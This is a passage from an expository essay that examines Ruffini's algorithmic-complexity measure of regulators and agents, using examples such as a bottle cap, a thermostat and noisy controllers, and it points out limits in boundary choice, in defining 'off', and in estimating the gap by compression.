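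If an observer could establish by other means that M(W:R) was large, that would be good evidence about the regulator's origin. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proves that no procedure, even a randomized one, can start from nothing and reliably create an object that shares a lot of information with a given string. The shared information therefore almost certainly passed from the world to the regulator, from the regulator to the world, or to both from a common source. Learning, evolution and design can all transfer information in this way, but so can copying.

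Filan's bottle cap shows how the shared information may come from the designer. When somebody carries a bottle of water around, the amount of water in it stays constant if the cap is on but depends on every jolt if the cap is off. The cap therefore qualifies as a good regulator, although it isn't an optimizer. It also shares some information with its world, because its designer made the thread fit the neck of the bottle.

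### Simple outputs and complicated goals

The gap D is higher when a regulator makes the output simpler, whatever the regulator's goal is. A novelist at a typewriter therefore gets a strongly negative D, because the pages would otherwise stay blank and the novel takes many bits to describe. Someone who shuts down a radio station gets a high D, since silence is much simpler to describe than the programmes it replaces.

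Ruffini partly addresses this by applying the measure to a record of errors instead of the raw output. A complicated heating schedule, for example, makes the temperature of a well-controlled house complicated too, but the difference between the temperature and the schedule stays close to zero. This works if the observer knows the schedule, but an observer who is trying to discover the goal can't calculate the errors. In the novelist's case, the "schedule" would be the novel itself.

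Even a record of errors doesn't show whether the regulator is succeeding. A thermostat that keeps the house exactly 10 degrees too hot produces a constant error, which is nearly as easy to describe as a constant zero.

*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026) gives a sharper example of this problem. A coin toss sets a target of 0 or 1. A sensor reads the target with a 10% chance of error, an internal channel passes the reading on with a 5% chance of error, and an actuator produces the response with a 10% chance of error. One controller acts to match the target, while the other inverts that action. Both carry the same amount of information at every stage, but the first matches the target 78.8% of the time and the second only 21.2%.

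Ruffini's measure can't distinguish these two controllers either. If both face the same targets and noise, one is wrong exactly when the other is right. Swapping the zeros and ones in one controller's error record therefore gives the other's record, so their complexities differ by at most a constant.

LuValle and colleagues do prove a version of the claim that regulation requires information. If a controller is wrong with probability e, and e is less than one half, then each of the three stages has to carry at least

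1 + e log2 e + (1 - e) log2(1 - e)

bits per target. For the controller that is right 78.8% of the time, this is about 0.25 bits. The proof assumes that nobody can predict the target and that no other route leads from the target to the response. Unlike Ruffini's theorem, it concerns information that passes through the controller while it works, so it doesn't require the controller's program to contain any facts about the world beforehand.

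### The "as if" objective

Ruffini's third theorem attributes an objective to the regulator. It compares the algorithmic probabilities of the two outputs:

log2 (m(on output) / m(off output)) = D, up to a constant

Ruffini concludes from this that the regulator behaves as if it were minimizing the complexity of the output. But the equation is just the coding theorem applied twice, and it holds for any two strings, whatever produced them. A large gap also doesn't show that a device minimized the complexity, because a device that reduces it from 1,000,000 bits to 900,000 has a large gap even if another device could have reduced it to 100.

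Ruffini adds a planner to complete the picture of an agent. The planner is the function that determines the regulator's next signal from the signals exchanged so far. Ruffini acknowledges that every deterministic regulator trivially has such a function, and that the theorem offers a way to represent the regulator rather than an explanation of how it works. The representation fits a bottle cap as well as it fits a person, so it can't help an observer tell them apart. Virgo and colleagues also treat the model as something an observer can attribute to a successful regulator.

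*Pattern, Persist!* keeps the "as if" reading but adds the condition that a persisting pattern is an agent only if it contains the regulator that maintains it. This would exclude a room whose temperature depends on a thermostat elsewhere in the building. Whether a pattern counts as an agent therefore also depends on where the observer draws its boundary.

### Making the comparison in practice

In the journal version, Ruffini accepts that the observer must first draw a tentative boundary around the suspected agent, and proposes trying many boundaries and picking the subsystems with the largest gap. In a recording studio, this method could rank the mute button above the musicians.

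The choice of boundary can affect other measures of regulation too. LuValle and colleagues experimented with a row of cells in which a small region followed one rule and its surroundings another. For one pair of rules, influence flowed mainly into the region when it was 6 cells wide and mainly out when it was 20. Widening the region also changed which rule the added cells followed, so the boundary alone may not explain the reversal.

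The observer also has to decide what "off" means. For a thermostat, it could mean turning the heater off or running it at a constant rate, and the two choices may give different gaps. In a cellar where the temperature hardly varies anyway, the gap will be small under either choice, however good the thermostat is.

A fair comparison requires the same world in both runs. In a simulation, an engineer can start both runs from the same state and replay the same weather. In a real house, the engineer must compare different days, so some of the difference in output may come from the weather. Ruffini recommends repeating the paired runs and including a randomized regulator as a control. Repetition can show that the regulator makes a difference, but not that it contains a model, because a world that goes quiet after 20 ones will do so every time.

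Finally, the observer has to estimate both complexities, for example by compressing the two records with the same program. Compressed sizes are upper bounds on the complexities, so the estimated gap can be too high or too low. Suppose the regulator replaced the pseudorandom generator's million bits with zeros. Those bits can be described in at most 4,256 bits, but the gap estimated with a compressor would be more than 200 times the true one.
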